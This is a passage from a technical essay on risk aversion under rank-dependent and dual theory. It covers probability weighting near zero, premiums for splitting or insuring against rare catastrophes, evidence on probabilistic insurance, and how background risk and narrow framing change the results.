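Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed in the 1960s that an expected-utility agent's premium for a small risk is about half the variance times −U″/U′. Eeckhoudt and Laeven's result has the same form, but its weighting term uses the maxiance (the average gain from taking the better of two draws) in place of the variance.

To get from D back to C, replace the zero in the middle of D with a coin toss for plus or minus s. On its own, the toss has a variance of s². Its maxiance is ½s, because the better of two tosses is a win with probability ¾. But the toss takes place only if the middle outcome comes up, which has probability 2ε, so both measures have to be scaled down. The variance is an average over single draws, so it shrinks by a factor of 2ε, to 2εs². The maxiance compares two independent draws, and the chance that both reach the toss is (2ε)², so it shrinks to 2ε²s.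 In these terms,

μ ≈ (variance/4s) × (−U″/U′) + (maxiance/4s) × (−h″/h′)

A DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² values a gamble by the worse of two draws. The spread in the middle therefore matters to it only when both draws land there, which is why the DT premium contains a squared term.

This scaled maxiance concerns a change in the spread that leaves some risk in place, whereas the maxiance of a whole gamble gives the premium for removing the risk altogether. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has a whole-gamble maxiance of 9.9, which shrinks almost in proportion to the probability of the loss. This maxiance includes pairs of draws in which only one is a loss, which are far more common than pairs with two losses.

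The variance and the maxiance also react very differently to large losses. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 10, but the variance rises from 9,900 in the first case to 99,900 in the second, while the maxiance rises only from 9.9 to 9.99. Mohammed (2026) explains in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?*, a comparison of ways to price insurance, that the maxiance is half the Gini mean difference, which is the average gap between two independent draws. The maxiance is finite whenever the mean is finite. The variance is infinite for some of the heavy-tailed distributions that insurers fit to catastrophe losses, so a formula based on variance can't be used for them.

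### The matching risk premium

Instead of improving the odds of C, the agent could give up money in D. Lower D's middle outcome from 0 to −λ until the agent is indifferent between C and D. Eeckhoudt and Laeven show that for small payoffs and probabilities

λ ≈ −½s² U″(w)/U′(w) − ½εs h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)

The formula extends to small zero-mean risks with more than two outcomes, as does the one for μ. In this formula, the utility term is proportional to s² and the weighting term to s, so the weighting term is first-order when the payoffs shrink and ε stays fixed. These orders are the reverse of those for μ.

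The agent gives up λ only if the middle outcome occurs, so it gives up 2ελ on average. Cutting the probability of the loss by μ raises the mean of C by 2sμ. At this level of approximation the two amounts are equal, so sμ = ελ. For the DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p², s = 1,000, p₀ = ½ and ε = 0.1, λ is 100 and the agent gives up 20 on average, while the exact μ of 0.0099 raises the mean by 19.8.

*Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2015) describes the same reversal: the risk premium under the dual theory has the form of the probability premium under expected utility, and vice versa.

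The curvature of utility doesn't affect whether an investor puts a first, tiny amount into an asset, because any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over such small stakes. Suppose an asset loses 1 or gains 3 per unit invested, with equal chances, and the investor can put in any amount. With the weighting function h(p) = 2p − p², the loss gets a weight of h(½) = 0.75, so the weighted return is −0.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 0. An RDU investor with concave utility therefore stays out, however strong the curvature. If a probability of 0.1 moves from each return to the midpoint, a gain of 1, the asset becomes attractive, and the middle return has to fall to 0.8 before the investor stays out again. In Eeckhoudt and Laeven's formula, this reduction of 0.2 comes entirely from the maxiance term.

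### Which assumptions a catastrophe breaks

The approximation for μ rests on four assumptions:

- U and h are twice continuously differentiable.
- Both have positive slopes.
- p₀ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and stays fixed while ε shrinks.
- The payoffs are small.

A rare catastrophe always violates the last of these, because the loss stays large however unlikely it becomes, and it usually violates the third as well. In the pooling example, a person who shares a loss goes from losing ℓ with probability ε to losing ℓ/2 with probability 2ε. This has the form of C and D, with outcomes ℓ/2 above and below the middle one, but p₀ equals ε, so p₀ falls to zero as ε does. The smoothness of h at zero then matters too, and some widely used weighting functions have infinite slope there.

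Ewald (2026), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, shows how badly the small-payoff assumption can fail even under EU. Ewald fixes a loss, lets its probability p fall to zero, and adds a small gain in the other case to keep the mean at zero. The variance goes to zero, so the risk looks small by the usual standard. But Arrow and Pratt's approximation stays wrong by a constant factor. With constant absolute risk aversion a and a loss of ℓ, the true premium is larger than the approximate one by a factor that tends to

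2(e^(aℓ) − 1 − aℓ)/(aℓ)²

For a = 0.001 and a loss of 1,000, the true premium is about 718p, which is 1.44 times the approximation of 500p. For a loss of 5,000, the true premium is about 142,400p, which is 11.4 times the approximation of 12,500p.

Pratt's derivation assumed that the average cubed deviation becomes negligible next to the variance, which is true when the stakes shrink. When only the probability shrinks, the cubed deviation is about pℓ³ and the variance about pℓ², so their ratio stays at about ℓ. The approximation still has the right order, since the approximate and exact premiums are both proportional to p, but we can't use its size to predict what the agent will pay.

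### An exact comparison for a large loss

For a large loss it is safer to skip the approximation and calculate the premium directly from the definitions. One option loses ℓ/2 with probability 2ε. The other loses the whole of ℓ with probability ε − μ. Apart from these losses, both leave wealth at w. An RDU agent is indifferent when

h(ε − μ) d(ℓ) = h(2ε) d(ℓ/2)

Suppose h has a finite, positive slope at zero. For small probabilities, h(p) is then close to h′(0)p, so h′(0) appears on both sides and cancels:

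μ/ε → 1 − 2d(ℓ/2)/d(ℓ)

The limit depends only on how bad the whole loss is compared with half of it. If utility is linear, the whole loss is twice as bad as half of it, and the limit is zero. If utility is concave, the whole loss is more than twice as bad, and the limit is positive.

With constant absolute risk aversion, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(e^(aℓ/2) + 1), which is about 0.25 when aℓ = 1 and 0.85 when aℓ = 5. At aℓ = 5, the agent takes the single large loss only if its probability drops from ε to about 0.15ε. It would accept an average loss more than six times as high to avoid facing the full ℓ. The small-payoff formula, aℓ/4, is accurate at aℓ = 1 but gives 1.25 at aℓ = 5, which is impossible because the probability would have to fall by more than its full value.

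The table gives the exact value of μ/ε for agents with h(p) = 2p − p². The DT agent has linear utility, and the two RDU agents have constant absolute risk aversion.

| Probability ε | DT | RDU, aℓ = 1 | RDU, aℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.296 | 0.863 |
| 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.2497 | 0.8497 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.2454 | 0.8484 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.2449 | 0.8483 |

An EU agent with the same utility would have a value close to the one in the bottom row at every small ε. The rest of each RDU entry is due to weighting. At ε = 0.01, weighting accounts for about 2% of the premium when aℓ = 1 and under 0.2% when aℓ = 5.

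An RDU agent's attitude to a rare, large loss is first-order because of its utility. The attitude remains if the weighting function is made smoother or removed entirely. The limit is zero only if utility is linear. An engineer who wanted a second-order agent would have to straighten the utility function over the whole range of the loss, because the limit depends on how d(ℓ/2) compares with d(ℓ), and not just on the curvature near current wealth.

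Weighting still affects the fee for removing the risk altogether, which is approximately h(ε)d(ℓ)/U′(w) when ε is small.

For the logarithmic agent with wealth of 2,000 and a loss of 1,000, the limit of μ/ε is 0.17. This is the 41% limit on a partner's extra risk from the pooling example, expressed as a probability premium. As the loss approaches the agent's entire wealth, d(ℓ) grows without bound and the limit approaches 1.

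A larger pool raises the premium. If n people split the loss, each loses ℓ/n with probability nε, and the limit is 1 − n·d(ℓ/n)/d(ℓ). With constant absolute risk aversion and ten people, the limit is 0.39 when aℓ = 1 and 0.96 when aℓ = 5. The calculation assumes that nε is still small and no two members have a loss at the same time.

Utility also determines the direction of the attitude. In cumulative prospect theory, utility is usually convex for losses, so two half-losses feel worse than one whole loss. If d(ℓ) grows like ℓ^0.9, the limit is 1 − 2^0.1, about −0.07, and the agent prefers the single large loss when both options have the same mean. Pessimistic weighting can reverse this preference only for fairly likely losses. With h(p) = 2p − p², the agent shares the loss when ε is above about 0.126 and keeps all of it when ε is lower.

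## Weighting functions near probability zero

A rare catastrophe is at the very bottom of an agent's ranking, so a DT agent weights it by the value of h just above zero. If its probability is one in a thousand, the value of h at ½ has no effect on how much the agent will give up to avoid it. The standard weighting functions differ most near zero. With typical parameters, Tversky and Kahneman's inverse-S curve multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by 72, while Prelec's multiplies it by about 4,000, even though the two curves look much alike when drawn from 0 to 1.

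Suppose utility is linear, so that only h matters, and the catastrophe is a loss of ℓ with probability ε. The agent may be able to split the loss, accepting a loss of ℓ/2 with probability 2ε instead, or eliminate the risk by making a sure payment. The pooling example showed that an agent can value these options very differently, so we need to calculate their values separately.

### Splitting the loss

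With linear utility, the probability premium μ for splitting solves

h(ε − μ) = ½h(2ε)

This is the pooling choice again, so p₀ equals ε and shrinks with it. Letting p₀ shrink makes no difference if h has a finite, positive slope and a finite second derivative at zero. Expanding both sides around zero gives

μ ≈ −½ε² h″(0)/h′(0)

which is the formula for an interior p₀ with p₀ replaced by zero. For h(p) = 2p − p² the premium is about ½ε², so the agent is second-order.

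Letting p₀ shrink does matter for a power function, h(p) = p^γ with γ between 0 and 1. Its slope is γp^(γ−1), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The condition for μ becomes (ε − μ)^γ = ½(2ε)^γ. Taking the 1/γ-th power of both sides gives ε − μ = 2^(1−1/γ) ε, so

μ/ε = 1 − 2^((γ−1)/γ)

The right side does not depend on ε. With the square root (γ = ½) it equals ½, so at every scale the agent accepts the single large loss only if its probability is cut in half. Weighting alone produces this first-order attitude, even though the weighting function is smooth at every probability above zero. If p₀ stays fixed at, say, 0.3, the same agent's attitude is second-order, by Theorem 5.1.

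In the pooling example, an agent that weights probabilities by their square root will share its risk with a partner whose loss is up to three times as likely as its own. With 2p − p² and a 1% risk, the partner's loss could be at most 1% more likely. Eeckhoudt and Laeven conclude that a second-order agent shares a small risk only on fair terms. This holds when the weighting function's slope at zero is finite, but it fails for the square root and for Prelec's function, which their paper otherwise allows.

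In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) derives his curve from an assumption about how preferences change when a success requires several independent wins in a row. He uses the same curve for losses as for gains, which in the notation used here means

h(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

The curve given earlier counts probabilities from the best outcome, and another version counts them from the worst. Both are in use and they behave differently near zero, so the tables below include both.

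Prelec shows that if two probabilities shrink together in a fixed ratio, the ratio of their weights tends to 1. He argues that this fits the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. When a loss is split, doubling its tiny probability therefore barely matters to the agent, while halving its size matters a great deal. Suppose someone instead offers to cut the probability of the full loss from ε to cε, for some small fixed share c. To match the benefit of splitting, the cut must bring h(cε)/h(2ε) down to ½. But this ratio tends to 1 as ε shrinks, so the cut is eventually too small. This holds for every c above zero, so μ/ε tends to 1. The convergence is slow. With α = 0.65, μ/ε is 0.68 when ε is 1%, 0.81 when it is one in 10,000, and 0.87 when it is one in a million.

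### The exponent at zero

In all of these cases, the limit depends only on the exponent of h at zero, which is the number γ such that, near zero, multiplying a probability by any positive c multiplies its weight by about c^γ. The calculation for the power function applies in the limit, so μ/ε tends to 1 − 2^((γ−1)/γ). Any function with a finite, positive slope at zero has exponent 1, so the limit is 0. For Prelec's function counted from the worst outcome, the exponent is 0 and the limit is 1.

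| Weighting function | h(p) | Slope at zero | Exponent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2p − p² | 2 | 1 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), λ > 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Tversky–Kahneman | p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ) | infinite | δ |
| Goldstein–Einhorn | sp^r / (sp^r + (1 − p)^r), r < 1 | infinite | r |
| Prelec, counted from the best outcome | 1 − exp(−(−ln(1 − p))^α) | infinite | α |
| Power | p^γ, γ < 1 | infinite | γ |
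| Prelec, counted from the worst outcome | exp(−(−ln p)^α) | infinite | 0 |

The actuary Shaun Wang proposed the second function for pricing insurance. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the function converts a probability to a position on the bell curve, shifts that position by λ, and converts the result back to a probability. Its slope at zero is infinite, but its exponent is 1 because the slope grows more slowly than any power of 1/p as p approaches zero. So an infinite slope at zero is not enough to produce a first-order attitude to splitting.

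Wang's function also shows that the formal order can be a poor guide to behavior at realistic probabilities. For small ε, its μ/ε is roughly λ ln 2/√(2 ln(1/ε)), which tends to zero, so the attitude is second-order by Eeckhoudt and Laeven's definition. But μ/ε falls slowly. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.13 at 1%, 0.09 at one in 10,000 and 0.07 at one in a million, so it only about halves while ε falls by a factor of 10,000. Anyone who measured this agent's premiums at realistic probabilities would probably call its attitude first-order.

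Curved utility adds to the effect of a low exponent. If d(ℓ) is again the disutility of losing ℓ, the limit for an RDU agent is

μ/ε → 1 − 2[d(ℓ/2)/d(ℓ)]^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, this reduces to the earlier result, in which weighting drops out. With constant absolute risk aversion and aℓ = 1, the limit was about 0.24. A square-root weighting function raises it to 0.71. Utility alone therefore produces the first-order attitude to a rare, large loss only when the exponent γ is 1.

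### Buying out the risk

A DT agent will accept a sure loss of up to h(ε)ℓ to remove the catastrophe altogether. This is h(ε)/ε times the expected loss, εℓ. We call this ratio the sure-avoidance multiple.

In *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022) show that the same ratio is the highest price, relative to the expected payout, at which a buyer takes full cover. They call it the full-insurance bound, and it is the same for every concave utility function.

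If a pessimist's weighting function h is concave and not the identity, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, the multiple stays above 1 however small the probability is.

1. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the identity, so h(p) ≥ p everywhere.
2. Since h is not the identity, there is some probability q with h(q) > q.
3. The line from (0, 0) to (q, h(q)) has slope h(q)/q, and h lies on or above it between 0 and q. So h(p)/p ≥ h(q)/q > 1 for every p below q.
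4. The slope of h at zero is the limit of h(p)/p, so it is at least h(q)/q, and therefore above 1.

If h has a finite slope at zero, the agent pays about (h′(0) − 1)εℓ more than the expected loss to buy out a catastrophe, an excess proportional to ε. For h(p) = 2p − p² and a loss of 1,000, the excess is 9.9 when ε is 1% and 0.999 when it is 0.1%. The premium for splitting falls to about a hundredth of its value over the same drop in ε. So with the same h and the same loss, the agent's aversion is second-order when it splits a catastrophe and first-order when it buys one out. Under CVaR, h is a straight line near zero, so for small ε the agent pays nothing extra to split and 1/α times the expected loss for a buyout.

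Making h smoother can't remove the overpayment. Reducing it requires making the agent less pessimistic everywhere, because a concave curve never rises above its tangent at zero, so h(p) ≤ h′(0)p. To keep the multiple from ever exceeding 1.1, the weight on the bad side of a coin toss can be at most 0.55. The agent's premium for a toss of ±t is then at most 0.1t, compared with 0.5t when h(p) = 2p − p².

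An engineer could give up concavity instead. The function h(p) = p + p²(1 − p) has a slope of exactly 1 at zero and is never below p, so the agent is still weakly risk-averse. At ε = 1% its multiple is only 1.01. But h is convex near zero, so the agent prefers a single large loss to twice the chance of half that loss (μ/ε for splitting is about −0.01). A DT agent that is not risk-neutral and pays no more than the expected loss to remove very rare catastrophes must dislike some contractions of risk.

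Some weighting functions jump at zero. Jaspersen and colleagues list a "neo-additive" class that follows a straight line a + bp between 0 and 1 but equals 0 at p = 0. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.9, the agent would give up more than 5% of ℓ to remove any chance of losing it, even one in a trillion. If ε is below about 2.8%, this agent will not face the full loss instead of splitting it, however much the probability is cut, unless it is cut to zero.

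### Both quantities at 1%

The next table uses λ = 0.5 for Wang's function, α = 0.65 for both versions of Prelec's, and δ = 0.69 for Tversky and Kahneman's. The last value is Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for losses.

| Weighting function | μ/ε for splitting, ε = 1% | Limit of μ/ε | Multiple, ε = 1% | Multiple, ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.005 | 0 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
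| Wang | 0.13 | 0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Tversky–Kahneman | 0.30 | 0.27 | 4.0 | 72 |
| Prelec, from the best outcome | 0.33 | 0.31 | 4.9 | 126 |
| Square root | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Prelec, from the worst outcome | 0.68 | 1 | 6.7 | 4,040 |

At 1%, the square root has a larger multiple than the Prelec function in the last row, but a smaller premium for splitting. The multiple depends on how high the curve is at ε, while the premium depends on how much the curve rises between ε and 2ε. Most of the rise in Prelec's curve comes before 1%, and the curve is relatively flat at that point.

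Jaspersen and colleagues give the full-insurance bound and prove that, whenever h is strictly concave, it rises as the loss probability falls. Prelec published the limit for ratios of weights. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, give the infinite slopes of the Tversky–Kahneman and Prelec functions. The splitting limits in terms of the exponent, the classification of Wang's function and the figures in the tables are new calculations from the definitions. The concavity proof uses only textbook facts about concave curves.

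### The highest acceptable probability

The multiple also determines which risky actions the agent takes. Suppose an action brings a sure gain of b and a probability ε of losing ℓ, and doing nothing brings zero. A DT agent acts if h(ε)ℓ is at most b, so the highest ε it accepts is the one where h(ε) = b/ℓ. Vaidanis and Kountouris build their measure of risk sensitivity from acceptance thresholds like this one.

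| Weighting function | Highest acceptable chance of losing ℓ for a gain of ℓ/100 | For a gain of ℓ/1,000 | In place of a 2% chance of losing ℓ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (risk-neutral) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00% |
| Quadratic | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.995% |
| Wang | 1 in 425 | 1 in 6,050 | 0.87% |
| Tversky–Kahneman | 1 in 780 | 1 in 22,200 | 0.70% |
| Prelec, from the best outcome | 1 in 1,190 | 1 in 41,200 | 0.67% |
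| Square root | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.50% |
| Prelec, from the worst outcome | 1 in 35,600 | 1 in 310 million | 0.32% |

If the weighting function has a finite slope at zero, the highest probability of catastrophe the agent accepts for a small gain is a fixed fraction of the risk-neutral threshold, about half for the quadratic function. When the gain shrinks by a factor of ten, the agent's threshold therefore also falls by a factor of about ten. It falls by a factor of 100 with the square root function, and by a factor of nearly 9,000 with Prelec's function in the last row. For small enough gains, an agent using Prelec's function in effect refuses any action with a known chance of catastrophe. Since most ordinary actions carry some tiny chance of disaster, this agent would be nearly paralyzed if it followed the formula literally.

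The thresholds in the last column, where the alternative is a smaller loss that is also unlikely, all lie within a factor of about three of each other. An agent that will risk ℓ for a small gain only if the chance of losing it is at most 1 in 310 million will still accept a 0.32% chance of losing ℓ in place of a 2% chance of losing half as much. We therefore can't use an agent's refusals of single risks to predict how it chooses between two risks, or the reverse.

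### What people do with very small probabilities

The infinite slopes come from the formulas. Researchers usually fit these curves to choices with probabilities of 1% or more, so their values at one in a million are extrapolated. At 1%, the evidence for overweighting is strong, but people differ greatly.

Jaspersen and colleagues asked 94 people, mostly students, to each make 90 choices between a sure amount and a risky one, with losses of €10 or €20 and probabilities from 1% to 99%. They fitted the Goldstein–Einhorn function to the choices of 77 of them. The median person weighted a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 12%. The weight was about 2% at the tenth percentile and 44% at the ninetieth.

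Estimates from real insurance purchases tend to be lower. Jaspersen and colleagues use estimates that Levon Barseghyan and colleagues derived from households' choices of deductibles on home and car policies. The average loss probabilities ranged from 2.1% to 8.4%, and the estimated overweighting implies that a household will pay 1.5 to 4 times as much for cover as it would under EU. The two sets of estimates don't necessarily conflict, because these losses are more likely than those in the tables and multiples should be smaller at higher probabilities.

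Below 1%, many people seem to ignore the risk instead, as Tversky and Kahneman warned they might. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami recount that the graph of decision weights in the original 1979 version of prospect theory therefore had gaps at both ends. The later, cumulative version closed the gaps with a continuous function, which cannot represent people who ignore rare events.

The best-known evidence of neglect is a 1978 study of disaster insurance by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues. As al-Nowaihi and Dhami report, the subjects faced losses that grew as they became less likely, which kept the expected loss constant. Below a certain probability, the number who bought insurance dropped sharply, whether the price was fair, unfair or even subsidized.

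All the functions in the tables predict the opposite. An agent that weights probabilities by their square root will pay 100 to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and 10,000 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, although the expected loss is 10 in both cases. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) prove that people who weight probabilities by the existing functions would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at unfair prices and with fixed costs. They regard this as a serious defect of those functions.

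Their remedy joins three pieces of Prelec's function, and the bottom piece has an exponent α above 1. The slope at zero is then 0 instead of infinite, so the multiple tends to 0 and the agent eventually ignores the risk. This also reverses the agent's attitude to splitting. Near zero, even a slight cut in probability halves the weight, and μ/ε tends to −1. The agent will accept the full loss at a probability of nearly 2ε, almost the same as the probability of the half-sized loss it could have had instead.

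Neglect could also come from beliefs. A homeowner who thinks floods never reach the house has no reason to insure, whatever the shape of h. Jaspersen and colleagues cite recent experiments in which subjects who are told the probabilities do not underinsure against rare, large losses. They also cite the finding that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn about risks from experience and overweight them when they read a description. Someone who samples a 0.1% risk a hundred times will usually not see it happen. On this evidence, neglect in the field comes at least partly from what people believe the probability to be. al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention another possibility, that the population is split. Some people may attend mainly to the probability and dismiss anything below a threshold, while others attend mainly to the size of the loss, in which case an average curve would describe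 neither group.

### Insurance that might not pay

An insurance policy with a small chance of failing gives a sharper test of weights near zero. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house worth $125,000 with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 for full cover, but only $500 for a policy with a 1% chance, decided by drawing a random two-digit number, that the insurer would not pay after a fire. When the house was worth $250,000, the median prices were $1,300 and $900.

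The pattern also appeared with other kinds of insurance and among professionals. The 144 students surveyed about car insurance wanted a $100 premium reduced to $70 to make up for the same 1% failure rate, and 75 money managers wanted a $1,000 premium for insuring an international investment reduced to $750.

EU cannot produce reductions this large. With a logarithmic utility function chosen to fit the $700, the price of the unreliable policy should be $692.9952, about half a cent below a plain 1% discount. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty concave utility functions, some with extreme risk aversion, and the largest discount was 1.4%.

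The unreliable policy leaves a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing the house. Under DT, an agent that multiplies the two probabilities before weighting the result wants a discount of h(0.00005)/h(0.005). Like the premium for splitting, this ratio depends mostly on the exponent at zero.

| Weighting function | Predicted discount for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1.0% |
| Wang | 1.8% |
| Tversky–Kahneman | 4.3% |
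| Prelec, from the best outcome | 5.1% |
| Square root | 10% |
| Prelec, from the worst outcome | 23% |
| Median students' prices | 29% |

Wakker and colleagues published the 23% figure, and the other predictions follow from the same formula. They conclude that people buy insurance more because they overweight small probabilities than because their utility is curved. The data support a weighting curve that is very flat in relative terms between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. But if the agent weights the two stages separately, it gives the 1% failure rate a weight of 0.07, and the predicted discount drops to 7%. Wakker and colleagues prefer the version that multiplies the probabilities before weighting them because it fits better, although other researchers have favored weighting in stages in other settings.

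The students' prices for ordinary insurance fit Prelec's function much less well. Their median price of $700 was only 1.12 times the expected loss of $625 on the $125,000 house, while the function predicts about $6,500 with α = 0.65 and linear utility. If we read the median prices as a DT agent's choices, h(0.005) = 0.0056 and h(0.00005) = 0.0016, which are 1.12 and 32 times the probabilities. The function fits the ratio of these weights but overstates them by factors of about nine and seven. One explanation is that the students were roughly risk-neutral about an ordinary fire but strongly disliked an insurer that might cheat them by lottery. The prices were also hypothetical, and people often base such prices partly on what insurance normally costs.

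A related survey of 57 MBA students gives some support to the special role of certainty. They would pay a median of 95% of the full price for a policy that always covered 99% of the damage, but only 50% for one that had a 99% chance of covering all of it. The two policies have the same expected payout.

Later studies confirmed that people dislike unreliable insurance. In *Is default risk acceptable when purchasing insurance?*, Zimmer, Schade and Gründl (2009) found large reductions in willingness to pay whether they described the risk in words or numbers, and whether the cause was insolvency or a disputed claim. *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 181 participants and real money. Willingness to pay again fell sharply, so the effect is not just a product of hypothetical questions.

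Jaspersen and colleagues dispute how much weighting explains. Wakker and colleagues asked people what they would pay for a full policy, but real buyers also decide how much cover to take. Overweighting makes an unpaid claim seem more likely, which lowers demand, but it also makes the loss itself seem more likely, which raises demand. Jaspersen and colleagues used the preferences from their experiment to calculate how reliable an insurer must be before weighting predicts more cover than EU does. For a 1% risk at a price 10% above the expected payout, the average threshold was a 5% chance of being paid. At any realistic failure rate, weighting therefore predicts more demand for an unreliable policy than EU does, but in practice people buy less.

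Some people react more strongly than any of these functions predicts. In the 2009 study, a considerable fraction of consumers refused to accept any risk of default, but a DT agent with a strictly increasing h will always pay something for a policy that usually works. The neo-additive function with a jump of 0.05 comes close to predicting refusal. For the house in the original survey, it predicts that the agent will pay about 8% as much for the unreliable policy as for the reliable one.

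## Rare catastrophes among other risks and repeated choices

So far the agent has had one gamble while the rest of its wealth was certain. In practice an agent faces many risks at once and makes many choices in a row. Under DT, other risks nearly eliminate the aversion to small stakes, but they hardly change what the agent pays to avoid a rare loss much larger than all of them.

### A small gamble on top of other risks

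Suppose a DT agent's wealth W varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the gamble on offer. Economists call this background risk. Let F(x) be the probability that W is x or less, and let f be its density. The agent values its position at

V = ∫ x h′(F(x)) f(x) dx

Each level of wealth counts by its density times the slope of h at its rank. Now add an independent gamble tX. When t is small, one more unit at wealth x raises V in proportion to h′(F(x)). Since X is independent of W, its wins and losses fall on high and low ranks alike, so the first-order change in V is

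t × E[h′(F(W))] × E[X]

The middle factor is the average slope of h between 0 and 1, which is 1 because h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For a fair gamble, E[X] is zero, so the first-order effect is zero and only a second-order premium remains.

Without background risk, every loss ranks below every win, but with it, a loss of 10 in a good year can leave the agent better off than a win of 10 in a bad year. For h(p) = 2p − p² and a normally distributed background risk with standard deviation σ, the premium for a coin toss that wins or loses t is about 0.28t²/σ when t is much smaller than σ.

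| Coin toss for ±t | DT premium, no other risk | DT premium, background σ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 243 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00028 |

The background risk W has to be smoothly distributed for the first-order premium to disappear. If W takes one of N equally likely values that are far apart, the premium is t/(2N), which is smaller than before but still first-order. This premium comes from the kinks that Machina found at gambles that are already risky. A smooth distribution removes their effect here because a small independent gamble can change the agent's rank only slightly.

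### Narrow framing

This result makes it harder to explain people's caution about small bets by first-order risk aversion. *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation* (Barberis, Huang and Thaler, 2006) points out that people often turn down small, favorable, independent gambles, and that many non-expected-utility models have trouble explaining why. *Preferences with frames* (Barberis and Huang, 2009) restates the argument using a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100. Someone offered this toss usually already bears risk from a job, a house or shares. Combined with those risks, the toss offers diversification, which appeals even to a first-order risk-averse agent. People who refuse it are probably judging the toss by itself, which is called narrow framing.

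Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) made the argument much more general in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They prove that with enough background risk, accepting a small favorable gamble stochastically dominates refusing it, so every agent that prefers more money to less should accept, whatever its utility or weighting function. For a toss that wins $11 or loses $10, logistic background risk with a standard deviation of $200 is enough. Daily gains and losses on $100,000 in an index fund have a standard deviation of about $1,000. Yet in a survey by Barberis and colleagues of clients with median wealth above $10 million, 71% refused a hypothetical toss that wins $550 or loses $500.

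The theorem requires either a background with a long enough left tail or limited liability that sets a minimum level of wealth. Without that minimum, a background with a worst possible outcome never produces dominance, because the gamble can make that outcome slightly worse and some agents care only about the worst outcome. The DT calculation doesn't require the tail condition because it excludes such extreme agents.

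Experiments also show narrow framing directly. In a 1981 study by Tversky and Kahneman, described by Barberis and Huang, 73% of 150 subjects made a pair of choices that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, although the opposite pair gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that evaluating choices separately can lead to dominated combinations like this one unless the agent has constant absolute risk aversion. Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, compared data from three experiments with survey measures of subjects' finances and again found that people evaluate experimental payoffs in isolation.

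Weighting can still explain why an agent refuses small bets, but only together with narrow framing. It leads an agent to demand large premiums for small coin tosses, and to buy full cover for small losses at unfair prices, only if the agent ignores its other risks or has none.

### A loss larger than everything else

Now let the gamble be a loss of L with probability ε, independent of W. The chance of ending at x or below rises from F(x) to (1 − ε)F(x) + εF(x + L), and differentiating the agent's valuation at ε = 0 gives

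dV/dε = −∫ h′(F(x)) [F(x + L) − F(x)] dx

The bracket is the extra probability of ending at or below x if the loss happens, and its total area over all x is L. If L is far larger than the spread of the background, nearly all of that area lies at levels of wealth so low that the background alone would almost never reach them. F(x) is close to 0 there, so the slope is close to h′(0), and the cost of the risk is close to εL h′(0). The cost stays linear in ε, at nearly the same rate as with no background.

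| Size of the loss, in standard deviations of the background | Sure-avoidance multiple for small ε, h(p) = 2p − p² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

An agent can therefore be almost risk-neutral about everyday losses and still pay double the expected loss to remove a catastrophe. The linear formula no longer applies if h has an infinite slope at zero and the background risk has a worst case. The agent then pays close to h(ε)L to remove a large loss, which is about what it would pay without the background risk.

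The dominance theorem doesn't cover such gambles either. Mu and colleagues measure a gamble's riskiness as 1/a, where a is the level of constant absolute risk aversion at which an expected-utility agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. Suppose an action has a small probability ε of a loss L and brings a sure gain worth twice the expected loss. Its riskiness is about 0.8L, however small ε is. With a Laplace background (two exponential tails back to back), taking the action is dominant only if the background's standard deviation is at least 1.13L, so the agent's ordinary risks would have to be larger than the catastrophe.

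Background risk also affects the choice between one large loss and twice the chance of half of it. Without other risks, the DT agent's premium μ for splitting was second-order. With a normal background, the cost of a rare loss is about ε(2L − 1.13σ) when L is several times σ, and the limit of μ/ε becomes

1.13σ / (2L − 1.13σ)

This is about 0.06 for a loss of ten standard deviations and 0.006 for a loss of a hundred. Smooth weighting therefore produces a first-order attitude to splitting when wealth is uncertain, though a very weak one for a true catastrophe. The background risk makes the agent's valuation nonlinear in the size of the loss, as a concave utility function would.

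### Weighting each step or the whole run

Repetition raises a different problem. Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps and each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that ends the run. The chance of a catastrophe during the run is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%.

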